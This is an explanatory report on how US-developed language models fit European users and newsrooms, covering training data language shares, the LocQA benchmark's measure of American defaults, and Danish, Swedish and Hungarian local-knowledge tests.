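# Cultural bias and regional fit of US-developed language models for European users and newsrooms

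## How language models are built and what it means for one to fit a region

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models, and American companies make all three. Europeans use them in dozens of languages, and the models usually answer in the language of the question, but the answer may not suit the person who asked. *Regional fit* means how well a model's facts, language, values and professional norms suit users in a particular country or region. The relevant unit is often smaller than a language. A *locale* is a country or region together with the language people use there. German in Austria and German in Germany are separate locales, with different laws, courts and words for January.

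### From raw text to assistant

Developers build a model in stages, and the largest comes first. In *pre-training* the developer gathers trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), mostly from web pages, and trains the model to predict each token from those before it. At every position the model assigns a probability to each token that might follow. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the token that really did follow becomes more probable. In symbols, training minimises

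$$L = -\sum_t \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})$$

where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$. The formula has no term for truth and none for place. Suppose that "in an emergency, call" comes before 911 on thousands of pages and before 112 on a few dozen. Training then pushes the model towards 911. Context can pull the other way: Danish words earlier in the text make 112 more likely, provided the developer collected enough Danish pages on the subject. The product of this stage is a *base model*, which continues a text but does not reliably answer a question.

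*Instruction tuning* turns the base model into an assistant. People, or now often other models, write example requests with good answers, and the developer trains the model further on these examples.

The developer next trains the model on human preferences. Raters compare two or more answers to the same request, and a second model learns to predict their choices. It usually does this by giving each answer a score $r$, and the predicted chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is $1/(1+e^{r_B-r_A})$. The developer then trains the language model to produce answers with high scores, so it matters who the raters are. *ChatGPT is multilingual but monocultural, and it's learning your values* (Rettberg, 2022) reports, based on OpenAI's documents, that the company tuned ChatGPT's predecessor on the judgements of 40 contractors and acknowledged that the result leaned towards the values of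 English speakers.

Researchers use *post-training* for all the training that follows pre-training. *Fine-tuning* is any further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of texts. *Continued pre-training* means resuming plain next-word prediction on new material, such as a newspaper's archive.

The last layer involves no training. Before the user's first message, the company that runs the assistant inserts a system prompt, which is text that may set the tone, the date, the subjects to avoid and sometimes the user's country. A newspaper that builds a tool on another company's model writes its own system prompt. The model generates its response from these instructions, any documents or search results, and the user's question. Any of the layers could cause a poor regional fit, and only experiments that isolate one layer can show which does.

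### How much of the text is European

Few developers publish the language make-up of their training text. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, checked the documents behind 41 models or groups of models whose parameters anyone can download, which represent the more open end of the industry. Only two disclosed the language make-up of their pre-training data well enough to meet the paper's criterion. Meta's Llama 2 was one of them, but its successor, Llama 3.1, did not meet the criterion. The European Union now requires a public summary of training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets the minimum for that summary, but a developer can fill in the template without giving any percentages. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports more than 10 trillion tokens of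 text, with "strong English coverage" and substantial representation of the EU's official languages, which do not include Norwegian.

NVIDIA, the American chip company, discloses more. In December 2025 it released Nemotron 3 Nano, a small open model, along with token counts for fifteen languages other than English and a count of post-training examples. The percentages below are calculated from those counts.

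| Language | Pre-training tokens | Share of collection | Post-training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| English (web text only) | 5,310 billion | 50% | 16.2 million |
| Spanish | 469 billion | 4.4% | 252,000 |
| Italian | 299 billion | 2.8% | 252,000 |
| German | 147 billion | 1.4% | 252,000 |
| French | 140 billion | 1.3% | 252,000 |
| Danish | 118 billion | 1.1% | none listed |
| Polish | 105 billion | 1.0% | none listed |
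| Dutch | 89 billion | 0.8% | none listed |
| Swedish | 75 billion | 0.7% | none listed |

The English row leaves out scientific papers, reference books and computer code, so it understates the amount of English. The table also overstates the other languages' share, because its pre-training counts add up to the collection used for the previous model in the series. For the new model, NVIDIA cut non-English text from 30% of the total to about 18% and raised English web text to 58%. Norwegian is not among the nineteen foreign languages. In post-training, English examples outnumber German ones by 64 to 1, and the German examples are reasoning and translation exercises, which are unlikely to contain much about Germany.

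English also dominates what is probably the largest open collection, assembled by a European academic consortium. In *HPLT 3.0*, Oepen, Arefev and colleagues (2025) describe 30 trillion tokens in almost 200 languages, with English making up 55% of the tokens. By their counts, Spanish and French make up about 2% each, Czech 0.4% and Norwegian a little under 0.2%. The consortium set out to serve languages other than English, so the imbalance comes from the web text it had to draw on.

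Shares like these are a rough guide to what a model learns about a country. Developers repeat some sources in training and use only part of others. Rettberg noted that pages linked from the American forum Reddit supplied 4% of the tokens collected for GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, but 22% of its training mix. English text is also unevenly spread across English-speaking countries. In one filtered English web crawl that Rettberg cites, servers in the United States hosted 51% of the pages, although this overstates the share of American writing because many foreign sites rent American servers. Text in a language also isn't always about the places where people speak it. Other models generated nearly a third of NVIDIA's non-English tokens, and Oepen and colleagues plan to add text in the smaller languages by machine-translating good English documents. A page about American mortgages translated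 into Danish would help a model learn Danish grammar, but the facts it taught would still be about American mortgages.

### Five ways to fit badly

The simplest mismatch concerns assumed facts. For example, a Dane might ask in Danish what number to call about a kitchen fire, without naming a country, and the model might answer 911. This is the *US default*, the tendency to give the American answer when a question doesn't specify a country. The same model may well answer 112 when asked "What is the emergency number in Denmark?", in which case it has the right fact but applied the wrong country to the first question.

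Missing local knowledge is a separate problem, and naming the country in the prompt does not fix it. The training text may contain only one paragraph, in English, about a children's programme that many Norwegians of fifty remember. Rettberg suspected that most of what ChatGPT could say about Norwegian culture came from English sources and was translated for the user.

Models can make mistakes in the language itself. In a comment on Rettberg's post, Melania Berbatova, a doctoral student in Sofia, reported that the first version of ChatGPT made up Bulgarian words and often mistook Bulgarian for Russian. A subtler failure is to produce sentences that are grammatically correct but that no native speaker would write.

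Values are harder to assess than facts. The answer matters to a Danish employee who asks a model how to disagree with a manager, but no answer is right in the way that 112 is the right emergency number. Researchers usually put survey questions to a model and compare its answers with those of people in a given country. They call the closeness of the two *cultural alignment*. An early study from the University of Copenhagen, *ChatGPT promotes American norms and values* (2023), found that the chatbot reflected American norms even in answers about other countries.

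Professional norms are the rules of a trade or a publication. Swedish newspapers often withhold the name of a person suspected of an ordinary crime, while American papers usually print it. A model that drafts a court report in flawless Swedish but names the suspect has broken the newspaper's norms. Rettberg saw a milder mismatch in ChatGPT's tendency to use American templates such as the three-paragraph essay and the self-help list.

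A model can have one of these faults without the others, so it is useful to keep them separate. A model that gives 911 as the emergency number may do so in perfect Danish. An Irish user can get faultless English and the wrong country's tax rules. A model may know Danish employment law in detail and still give the advice an American careers coach would give. A good score on a *benchmark*, a fixed set of test questions or tasks with a scoring rule, therefore covers only the kind of fit that the benchmark measures. The remedies also differ. A newsroom can use a style guide to instruct a model not to name suspects, but a style guide can't give the model knowledge of forty years of municipal politics. Fluency makes the other faults worse in one respect, because people take it as a sign of competence. Rettberg, who was surprised at how good the Norwegian was, called the ability "potentially very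 misleading" for that reason.

### In newsrooms and outside them

European newsrooms use AI to transcribe interviews, suggest headlines, summarise documents, translate copy and write first drafts. Their exposure to the five faults differs by task. A transcript mainly has to get the names and the dialect right, a headline depends on idiom and house style, and a translation depends on both languages. A draft written from a short prompt can show all five faults, because the model supplies most of the content.

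Publishers seldom build the underlying technology, so they take on the regional fit of the models they rent. Columbia Journalism Review's *Artificial Intelligence in the News* (2024) drew on interviews with 134 news workers at 35 organisations in the United States, Britain and Germany, including Der Spiegel, the BBC and the German news agency dpa. Many of the most useful applications were mundane, such as automatic transcription. The organisations relied on Google, Amazon and Microsoft for these and much else, because only the largest could afford the computing power and specialists. The interviews ended in September 2023 and did not include local newspapers, which presumably have even less choice.

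*Cultural resistance hampers use of AI in newsrooms, new global survey finds* (Mayhew, 2026) summarises a more recent survey of what holds newsrooms back, conducted by the consultancy FT Strategies and the publishers' association WAN-IFRA, with 448 respondents in 86 countries, 43% of them in Europe. Lack of technical skill was a barrier for 61%, and resistance or scepticism among staff for 52%. There was no formal training in new skills in 61% of newsrooms. FT Strategies advises publishers on such matters, so one may discount its enthusiasm for training, but the lack of training still bears on regional fit, because an experienced subeditor will catch a foreign idiom but needs some idea of where to look to catch an American assumption in a summary of a pension reform.

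The public uses the same models for almost anything, and no editor checks the output. The University of Copenhagen mentioned slogans, poetry, diets and relationship advice as early as 2023, and Norwegian media executives worried about students using them for schoolwork.

### How the worry reached the media industry

Rettberg's phrase "multilingual but monocultural" spread quickly. In May 2023 Sven Størmer Thaulow, head of data and technology at the Nordic newspaper group Schibsted, quoted it to Norwegian media executives in Bergen. *We need a Norwegian language model*, an account of the speech by NorwAI, the research centre that was building such a model, gives his three reasons for wanting one. First, a model trained on large amounts of Norwegian would write the language better; Schibsted estimated that only 0.36% of ChatGPT's training text was Norwegian. Second, Norway should control its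 own infrastructure rather than depend on foreign companies. Third, models should reflect Norwegian culture rather than an American view of the world, above all because children were using ChatGPT as something like a personal textbook. Thaulow's slides for a wider audience, *The importance of Nordic large language models*, made the same case for the whole Nordic region, citing better handling of local languages, control of infrastructure and "our value sets".

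The 0.36% figure was a guess about data that OpenAI had not disclosed, though the open web collections suggest that the order of magnitude was right. The argument about infrastructure has little to do with regional fit, because a foreign model could suit Norwegians perfectly and still leave them dependent on its owner. Thaulow was also involved himself. Schibsted (2023) disclosed that he chaired NorwAI and that the group had given NorwAI thousands of articles to train on. *NorwAI’s Large Language Models* (2026) documents the result of the plan, a family of Norwegian models open to Nordic companies, organisations and students. Some of them were built by further training existing models.

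Rettberg's own post reached a different conclusion from Thaulow's speech. Users all over the world were rating ChatGPT's answers, and OpenAI knew which country each of them was in, so she reasoned that the company might learn Norwegian values from its customers, making a Norwegian AI unnecessary. In the comments, however, she leaned towards wanting more countries to train their own. Her diagnosis of the problem was more widely accepted than her doubt that a national model was needed. NordForsk's *Culture-Sensitive Assessment and Adjustment of Large Language Models*, which presents a research project on the Nordic and Baltic countries, takes it as widely acknowledged that the leading models are "English-dominated and monocultural".

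The case for local models rests on four claims:

1. The mismatch exists: US-developed models fit European users and newsrooms worse than they should.
2. Training and developers' choices cause it.
3. It changes professional output, meaning the text and the judgements that journalists actually produce with these tools.
4. Local training repairs it, and does so better than cheaper measures such as instructions, style guides or local source documents.

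Each of the four claims can be true while the next is false, though people who accept the first tend to accept the fourth as well. If a model gives American answers because of who rated its answers, and not because it read too little Norwegian, more Norwegian text might do little good. The fault may also be real but never reach a reader, because a subeditor rewrites the draft. The fourth claim is the hardest to establish because it is a comparison. Adding a line to a system prompt that names the country takes almost no computing power, while a single experimental Norwegian model had occupied the largest computing cluster in Norway for three months, by Thaulow's account in NorwAI's report.

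## American facts in answers to questions asked in European languages

A model can wrongly give an American answer because it assumes the question is about the US or because it lacks local knowledge, and a good test has to distinguish these causes. A question that names Germany tests local knowledge, because the model doesn't have to infer the country. To detect the US assumption, researchers have to leave the country out, as users do when it seems obvious.

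A model can have local knowledge and still fail to use it in its answers. In *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026) wrote conversations in which a user from one of ten countries mentions one or two clues to their country, such as having bought a thermometer from the French chain Fnac, and then asks about a temperature, price or distance in a picture. The best model in each of four families could name the user's country about 80% of the time after one clue and almost always after two. These models did much worse at answering in that country's units. When told to work out the user's background before answering, the largest models nearly closed the gap, so they already had the necessary facts. *The Culture Within* (2026) reports a similar pattern for social norms. When three open models wrote freely, they matched the norms of five English-speaking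 countries better than those of 70 others by 22 to 26 percentage points. The difference was at most 11 points when they picked from a list of options.

### The LocQA benchmark

*Location Not Found* (Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues, 2026), from Google Research, measures the US default most directly. Its benchmark, LocQA, is built from 44 short questions whose answers depend on the country, such as "What is the retirement age?", "When does the fiscal year start?" and "What is the national currency?". Bilingual annotators translated the questions into 12 languages and looked up the answers for each country where at least a million people speak the language natively, producing 2,156 answers across 49 locales. The six European languages are English, French, German, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish. The benchmark omits Dutch and all Nordic and Slavic languages.

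LocQA's translators had to avoid words that would reveal the country. In Hebrew, for example, they had to use the general word for "parliament" instead of *Knesset*, which would have identified Israel. Real users often include such clues. Someone in Hamburg is more likely to ask how many seats the *Bundestag* has than how many "the parliament" has, so LocQA is harder than everyday use in this respect.

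The researchers put each question once, in each language, to 32 models, with no instructions and no hint of a country. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, then acted as judge. It read each response and listed which of the known answers the response had offered as correct. For a language $L$, the global bias is

$$B_{US} = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q}\mathbb{I}\big(A_{US}(q) \in M(q,L)\big) \;-\; \frac{1}{|Q|\,|C_L|}\sum_{q}\sum_{c \in C_L}\mathbb{I}\big(A_{US}(q) = A(q,c)\big)$$

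Here $Q$ is the set of questions, $C_L$ the set of locales for the language, $M(q,L)$ the model's response, $A_{US}(q)$ the American answer and $A(q,c)$ the correct answer in locale $c$. The symbol $\mathbb{I}$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The first term is the observed frequency, the share of responses that contain the American answer. The second is the expected frequency, how often the American answer is also correct in the countries where people speak the language. Subtracting it corrects for coincidence. For example, the drinking age is 21 in both Indonesia and the United States, so a model that answers "21" in Indonesian may be right.

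A small invented example in German, with Germany, Austria and Switzerland as the locales, shows the arithmetic:

| Question | American answer | Locales that share it | Model's response | American answer present? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency number | 911 | 0 of 3 | "112. In the USA, 911." | yes |
| Legal drinking age | 21 | 0 of 3 | "16 for beer and wine, 18 for spirits" | no |
| Days of the weekend | Saturday, Sunday | 3 of 3 | "Saturday and Sunday" | yes |
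| Has the men's football team won the World Cup? | no | 2 of 3 | "Yes, Germany has won it four times" | no |

The observed frequency is 2/4 = 0.50. The expected frequency is (0 + 0 + 1 + 2/3)/4 ≈ 0.42, so the bias is only 0.08. If the model had added that Americans must be 21 to drink, the observed frequency would have been 0.75 and the bias 0.33. On the World Cup question, the model assumed Germany and so avoided the answer that the United States shares with Austria and Switzerland. Its bias towards Germany therefore lowered its score for American bias.

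Mor-Lan and colleagues averaged the score across the 11 languages other than English. Across all 32 models, the American answer appeared in 50% of responses, compared with an expected 26%, which gives an average bias of 0.24. Falcon 3, a small open model from Abu Dhabi, scored about zero. Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, scored highest at 0.42. The expected frequency is the same for every model, so about 68% of Grok's responses must have contained the American answer.

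The bias varied with the subject. It was 0.30 for questions about the state and the country, which cover government, infrastructure and everyday rules, but only 0.07 for leisure and culture and 0.05 for law. However, the last two categories contain only three questions each, and several rules that most people would call law, such as the drinking age and parental leave, count under the state. When Miao and colleagues gave no hint about the user, the models that guessed a country mostly guessed the United States, but they usually gave measurements in metric units, so the United States is not the default for everything.

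### What the American answers looked like

LocQA sorts the responses into types and finds that models much more often give the right French answer and add a remark about America than give French people an American answer, such as George Washington, instead. The average of 0.24 does not distinguish between the two.

| Type | What the model does | Example from LocQA | Share of responses |
|---|---|---|---|
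| Intrusion | Adds the American answer to a correct local one | Asked in Korean for the international phone code, it lists Korea, the US and Canada, and Japan | 17.5% |
| Selection | Picks the local option that matches the American one | Asked in Spanish for the emergency number, it gives 911, correct in Mexico but not in Spain | 8.7% |
| Erasure | Gives the American answer in place of the local one | Asked in French when "the constitution" was signed, it gives 17 September 1787 | 6.5% |
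| Framing | Explains the local answer by comparison with the US | Asked in Spanish about verb forms, it compares Spanish with English | 1.4% |

Most of the remaining American answers were correct by coincidence.

Intrusion does little harm to someone who reads the whole answer. The Korean user got the right code along with two useless ones. A journalist who sees an unrequested American figure in a draft can cut it, and the figure may even be a useful reminder that the rule differs between countries. The risk is greater when nobody reads the full answer, for instance when a newsroom tool extracts one number for a fact box. Erasure is less frequent, affecting about three of the 44 questions in each language (6.5%), but it is more serious because the reader has no alternative to compare. French readers will notice if an answer gives the date of their constitution as 1787, which is the date of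 the US one, but a Portuguese reporter has less reason to suspect an answer that says the fiscal year begins on 1 October, as the US federal one does.

Selection is weaker evidence of American influence than its name suggests. A model that gives 911 as the emergency number in Spanish is wrong for a user in Madrid, but it may be assuming the user is in Mexico, which has more Spanish speakers than any other country. The benchmark cannot distinguish that from assuming the user is in the United States.

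The Korean example also contains Japan's code, but the judge checked only for the American answer and the correct answers for countries that speak the language. LocQA therefore doesn't measure how often the models added a British, Japanese or Indian answer to a question in German. Some of the 17.5% may come from a general tendency to list well-known countries, including the United States. Mor-Lan and colleagues conclude that the models consistently use the United States as their point of comparison. They may well be right, but a control country would have made the case much stronger.

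### Instruction tuning and longer answers

Mor-Lan and colleagues compared about a dozen open base models with their instruction-tuned versions to see whether assistant training affects the default. They began every prompt with three solved examples that contained no regional information (what 2 + 2 makes, the largest ocean, the planet nearest the Sun) so that the base models would also give usable answers. In every model family, the instruction-tuned version had the higher global bias. Larger models also had higher global bias than smaller ones, with or without the tuning.

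The researchers explain the increase in global bias by arguing that instruction tuning teaches a model to offer more answers. The number of distinct valid answers per question (*answer multiplicity*) rose with instruction tuning in every case, and the size of the rise correlated strongly with the rise in global bias (r = 0.95). Instead of answering for one country, as a base model does, an assistant responds that it depends and lists several countries, including the United States.

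Part of that correlation comes from how the score is calculated. The expected frequency assumes one country per response, but the observed frequency counts the American answer anywhere in a list. In the German example above, a model that correctly reported the World Cup record of all three countries would score 1 against an expected 2/3 without mentioning the United States. Longer lists therefore raise the score even when the model has no preference for the United States. The finding that instruction tuning makes American answers more frequent stands, but it is weaker than the claim that instruction tuning makes models more American.

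The score also falls when a model gives no usable answer. The judge found none of the expected answers in 18.2% of responses from the instruction-tuned models, with rates from 5% to 51% across models. Some of these responses were vague or off the subject. In others, the model may have held back because the question was unclear, which is often the best thing to do. A score near zero can therefore come from appropriate caution or from useless answers. When the researchers left these responses out, the ranking of the models changed only moderately (rank correlation of 0.81 with the original).

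### When the user names the country

If models give American answers because they assume a question is about the US, naming the country should remove most of those answers. Mor-Lan and colleagues repeated the test with prompts such as "Locale: Mexico. What is the currency?" and examined the remaining errors. In more accurate models, the American answer tended to make up a larger share of the errors (r = 0.49 across all models, and 0.64 among those with more than 70% of answers correct).

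Better models can make fewer American errors when the country is clear, even if a larger share of their errors is American. Suppose a weak model makes 300 errors, 60 of them American, and a strong one makes 100, 35 of them American. The American share rises from 20% to 35%, while the number of American errors falls by about 42%. The test result still suggests that American errors decline more slowly than other errors as models improve. This is uncertain, because the judge was instructed to count the American answer even when a response mentioned it only for comparison.

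Giving someone a crisis helpline number for the wrong country can do real harm. In December 2025 Hart reported in *Chatbots are struggling with suicide hotline numbers*, an article for the technology site The Verge, that he had asked several chatbots for a helpline while in London. ChatGPT and Gemini gave British numbers at once. Anthropic's Claude, the Chinese model DeepSeek and the companion service Character.AI pointed to American ones, although some also listed a few international numbers or asked where he was. Claude could tell that he was in London when he asked it directly, so it had his location but had not used it. Once he said that he was in Britain, the bots he tested responded appropriately.

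Specialised apps did worse in a test of mental health chatbots by researchers in Poland. According to Wroclaw Medical University's *AI in Mental Health Crisis*, most gave American emergency numbers when they didn't have the user's location, and only just over half gave the right number once the researchers supplied the location. The rest failed even with that information, so a wrong assumption about where the user was cannot have been their only problem.

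### Austria, Switzerland and Belgium

For users in smaller countries, the wrong country is often a neighbour. LocQA measures this as *regional bias*. For each locale $c$ it divides the locale's observed share of the answers by its expected share:

$$B_R(c) = \frac{P_{\text{obs}}(c)}{P_{\text{exp}}(c)}$$

A value above 1 means that a country's answers appear more often than they would if the model treated all locales alike, and a value below 1 means they appear less often. An answer shared by several countries counts for each of them. In French, France scored above 1, while Haiti, Mali and the Democratic Republic of Congo scored below 1. In Spanish, answers favored the United States, Spain, Mexico and Argentina over Honduras, Bolivia, Nicaragua and El Salvador.

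The number of speakers accounts for 41% of the variation in $B_R$ between locales. On average, $B_R$ rises by 0.19 for every tenfold increase in the speaking population. Germany has about nine times as many people as Austria, so this trend would put Austria roughly 0.18 below Germany. This is only a rough estimate because population leaves most of the variation unexplained, but the trend is unfavourable for Austria, German- and French-speaking Switzerland, and French-speaking Belgium.

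The resulting errors are easy to overlook because the answers are true of a neighbouring country and sound right. An Austrian who asks in German how often parliamentary elections take place may be told every four years, which is the interval in Germany, when Austria votes every five. The same answer happens to be correct for a Swiss user, since Switzerland also votes every four years. A Belgian who asks in French how many seats the parliament has may be told 577, the size of the French National Assembly, when the Belgian Chamber has 150. Most Belgians speak Dutch, but LocQA does not include Dutch, so it cannot show whether Flemish users get answers meant for the Netherlands.

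Naming the country does not always help either. *Toward Human-Centered AI-Assisted Terminology Work* (2025) cites an experiment by Heinisch, who asked three models for Austrian terms and received some from Germany.

Instruction tuning tended to reduce regional bias but increase global bias, probably because answers listed more countries, though the correlation was not statistically significant (r = 0.47, p = 0.146). An Austrian is better served by an answer that covers Germany, Austria, Switzerland and, unnecessarily, the United States than by a confident answer for Germany alone. Some of what LocQA counts as American bias may therefore be a side effect of an improvement for small countries.

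The population trend also suggests that America is not a special case. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026), an evaluation of how models handle ambiguous questions, describes a general tendency to choose the most prominent reading, such as the American over the British or the film over the radio programme, even when the user meant the other one. The United States is the most prominent country for most subjects in the training text.

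### Newer models and real products

LocQA's judging looks sound. Humans agreed with the judge in 92% of the 80 cases they checked, and a second judge from a different company, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, produced almost the same global bias scores (r = 0.99). The small number of questions is a bigger weakness. Each model's score is based on 484 responses, but these are to 11 versions of the same 44 questions. Nine of the 44 concern language itself, such as the longest word in the dictionary, where the "American" answer is actually an English-language one. Only five of the 11 languages are European, so the average score of 0.24 isn't specific to Europe.

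Mor-Lan and colleagues presented the work in July 2026 at ACL, the main conference on computational linguistics, but the newest models they tested, among them GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, date from late 2025. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the test on the models of late 2026. Several other 2026 studies examined similar questions using somewhat newer models, and their results suggest that the language of the question matters more than LocQA's average implies.

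Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, gave seven models 60 prompts in English and Chinese on subjects such as unemployment insurance, without naming a country. A bilingual annotator labelled all 2,520 responses by hand. Without a system prompt, the four American models answered for the United States alone in 29.2% of cases in English and 0.8% in Chinese, where 42.9% of answers were for China. When the models were told to give a single answer, the US-only share rose to 69.6% in English and fell to zero in Chinese.

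The two benchmarks conflict less than they seem to, because Wang and Suresh labelled the main country in each response. An answer that covers China and adds a line about America would not count as American, so their Chinese result is closer to LocQA's low rate of erasure than to its high rate of intrusion. The study included no European language except English, so it is unclear whether German or Danish steers a model as strongly as Chinese does. The English result is discouraging for users in Ireland and Britain. Their language does not steer the model away from the United States, and without a system prompt, fewer than 1% of the American models' answers in English focused on any single country other than the United States or China.

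A benchmark of exam questions found a similar pattern in newer models. In *INCLUDE-2.0*, Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026) took questions from local exams in 91 languages and singled out those whose answers vary by country, such as questions about speed limits and voting ages. They then asked each of these in the original language and in English translation.

| Model | Country-dependent questions, local language | Same questions in English | Difference | Difference on questions with no regional content |
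|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.7% | 69.7% | 8.0 points | 5.6 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.2% | 71.6% | 4.6 points | 2.7 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75.9% | 67.7% | 8.2 points | 1.0 point |

All three models did better in the local language, presumably partly because it helped them pick the right country. The last column is a check because it covers subjects like physics and mathematics, which have the same answers everywhere. Gemini and GPT show most of the same advantage in those subjects, so it probably has more to do with imperfect translation than with picking the right country. For Claude, about seven points of the advantage remain after accounting for those subjects. The questions are multiple-choice, which makes them easier than LocQA's, because the American answer may not be among the options.

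Models default to an American perspective less often on real questions than on questions chosen to expose that default. In *WildSEEK*, Ceron, Baumann and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on queries that people had typed into chatbots. About 9% of the answers took an American perspective that the user had not asked for. With web search on, the figure was 13%, although Gemini's rate fell. Many of the queries have nothing to do with any country, which keeps the percentages low, and all of them were in English.

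Products also have information that LocQA leaves out. In *Location, Location, Generation*, Chen and Koudas (2026) tested in October 2026 how ChatGPT and Gemini use a person's location when they search the web, through the interfaces that companies use to build their own tools. Gemini followed the country of the internet connection, while ChatGPT ignored the connection and relied on the location that the application declared. On questions whose answers depend on the place, such as those about prices and laws, 77% of ChatGPT's answers for London, Dublin, Toronto and Sydney cited a source from the right country. With no declared location, ChatGPT asked for a ZIP code or a city in response to 63% of "near me" questions. When it did search, its sources resembled those for American cities much more than those for the four cities above.

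A Dublin newsroom that builds a research tool on ChatGPT's interface without specifying a location may therefore get searches meant for a user somewhere in the United States, even though every request comes from Ireland. Chen and Koudas asked all their questions in English. A Copenhagen newsroom that asks in Danish would presumably get more Danish sources, but their study did not test that.

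## Local knowledge and natural language

A model that identifies the right country also needs knowledge of the place and the ability to express it in words that people there would use. General measures of fluency are poor indicators of either ability.

### Danish questions written by Danes

*DaKultur* (Müller-Eberstein, Zhang and van der Goot, 2025) tested three language models on prompts written by native Danish speakers. Over two months, 63 people, recruited mainly through Danish universities and colleges, used an open web page to write prompts that required an understanding of Danish culture. They asked, for example, whether herring can go on French bread, whether a cyclist may turn left at a traffic light, and what to do with a 25-year-old who is single (Danes traditionally throw cinnamon on them). The models answered in shuffled order, and the participant accepted or rejected each answer.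 Five other Danish speakers then removed the prompts that were not specific to Denmark, about 6% of the total, which left 1,038 rated answers.

All three models were based on Llama 2 7B, a small open model that Meta released in 2023. The first was the base model, which the researchers instruction-tuned on examples translated automatically into Danish. The second was Meta's chat version with the same Danish tuning. The researchers trained the third, SnakModel, further on Danish text before giving it the same tuning. Participants accepted 13.9% of the first model's answers, 15.0% of the second's and 42.4% of SnakModel's. The first and third models differ only in the Danish pre-training, so comparing them isolates its effect fairly well. If the answers were evenly divided among the models, each percentage is based on about 346 answers, and chance would move it by about five points at most.

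Participants rejected answers because the content was wrong or incomplete, and almost never because of the quality of the Danish. The translated examples had got the models to reply in Danish instead of English, but had taught them little about Denmark.

SnakModel's advantage was greatest on food and traditions, where its acceptance rate was more than ten times that of the other models. It was smaller on trivia, geography and politics, which are closer to what a newsroom needs. Participants mostly avoided politically charged subjects. Even with the Danish text, Danes rejected more than half of the answers.

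*DaKultur* included no strong commercial model for comparison. *Are GLLMs Danoliterate?* (Holm, 2024), a master's thesis at the Technical University of Denmark, had already compared 28 models on eight Danish tasks and found OpenAI's well ahead of the rest. *DaKultur* is therefore good evidence that native text improves a weak model, but it gives no reason to think the improved model would beat the best American ones.

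### Facts about Sweden

*A Diagnostic Benchmark for Sweden-Related Factual Knowledge* (Kunz, 2025), from Linköping University, tests narrower knowledge. Two student assistants wrote its 1,293 questions, mostly about the guest hosts of *Sommar i P1*, a long-running Swedish radio programme, and otherwise about sports events. Some questions are easy, such as which singing competition the singer Tusse represented Sweden in. Others are obscure even to Swedes, such as what make of bicycle a cyclist named Stig Johansson rides in a long-distance race.

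No model answered much more than a quarter of the questions correctly. Google's Gemma 3, with 27 billion parameters, scored 25.0% in Swedish. EuroLLM, a European model a third of the size, scored 23.1%, as did a version of Meta's Llama 3 8B that the research centre AI Sweden had trained further on Scandinavian text. The original Llama 3 8B scored 19.9%. Wrong answers tended to be plausible inventions. For example, a smaller Gemma model described O-Ringen, a famous orienteering event, as a martial art with an obstacle course.

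The scoring is generous, because it checks only whether the right words appear somewhere in the response. Llama 3 earned full marks for calling Sven-Göran Eriksson a football coach, even though it also credited him with jobs he never had. But the benchmark has no human baseline, and few Swedes would do very well on the bicycle question. The student assistants made sure that a quick web search in Swedish would turn up every answer, so a model with search could probably do much better.

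Kunz also asked each question about Sweden in English. Of the questions that the largest Gemma model answered correctly in Swedish, it answered only 68% correctly in English. This inconsistency between languages seems to shrink as models improve, at least for subjects with no national content. *Benchmarking and Adapting LLMs for English-Swedish Medical Question Answering* (2026) reports that open models of 27 billion parameters or more, when allowed to reason first, answered 8–12% of medical questions correctly in only one of the two languages, compared with about 20% for smaller models.

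Further training on Scandinavian text also introduced errors. AI Sweden's version of Llama correctly answered 134 questions that the original had missed, many of them about Swedish actors and television presenters, but it missed 92 that the original had got right, including one about where the Gothenburg half marathon starts.

### Three languages, three histories

Answers about disputed history can also change with the language of the prompt. In a column for the technology site The Recursive, Boczka describes a model that called the inventor Nikola Tesla Serbian but, when prompted in Croatian, called him Croatian. Tesla was born to a Serb family in what is now Croatia, so there is some basis for each answer, but neither contained any sign of doubt.

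The column then describes thirty "duels" in Croatian, Serbian and Hungarian on subjects such as Tito's legacy, the wars of the 1990s and NATO's 1999 bombing campaign. Answers in Serbian leaned towards shared victimhood and those in Croatian towards legal argument and individual responsibility, while answers in Hungarian were more detached and factual. In seven of the thirty duels, a model made up historical facts, usually to reach a compromise. One answer repeated old propaganda that presented the killing of ethnic minorities as justice.

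Thirty comparisons are very weak evidence. Seven out of thirty would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 12% to 41% even if the thirty were a random sample, which they were not. They cover three languages, several models and at least six subjects, so each national pattern rests on only a handful of answers. The prompts are a worse problem, because each one told the model to speak as a proud national voice, so an answer that took the Serbian side in Serbian was following instructions. The column does not name the models or explain who judged the answers. A model's answers also vary from one run to the next, so a tester has to repeat each question many times before a difference between two languages means much. The duels are useful examples of what can go wrong, but they do not show how often a neutral question from a reporter in Zagreb would produce the same slant.

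Boczka's other, larger test fits the Danish result. It has 100 riddles about the songs, poets and school history that Hungarians grow up with. Leading models, again unnamed, scored 80–100% for the quality of their Hungarian but averaged 48% for factual accuracy when Boczka used them through the developers' programming interfaces. One middle-aged Hungarian scored 95%. In 600 outputs, Boczka counted 193 confident fabrications and only 12 admissions of uncertainty.

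### Grammatical Swedish and idiomatic Swedish

Linguists call the traces that a source language leaves in a translation *translationese*. Gellerstam introduced the term in 1986 in a study of Swedish novels translated from English. Even a good translation can have these traces.

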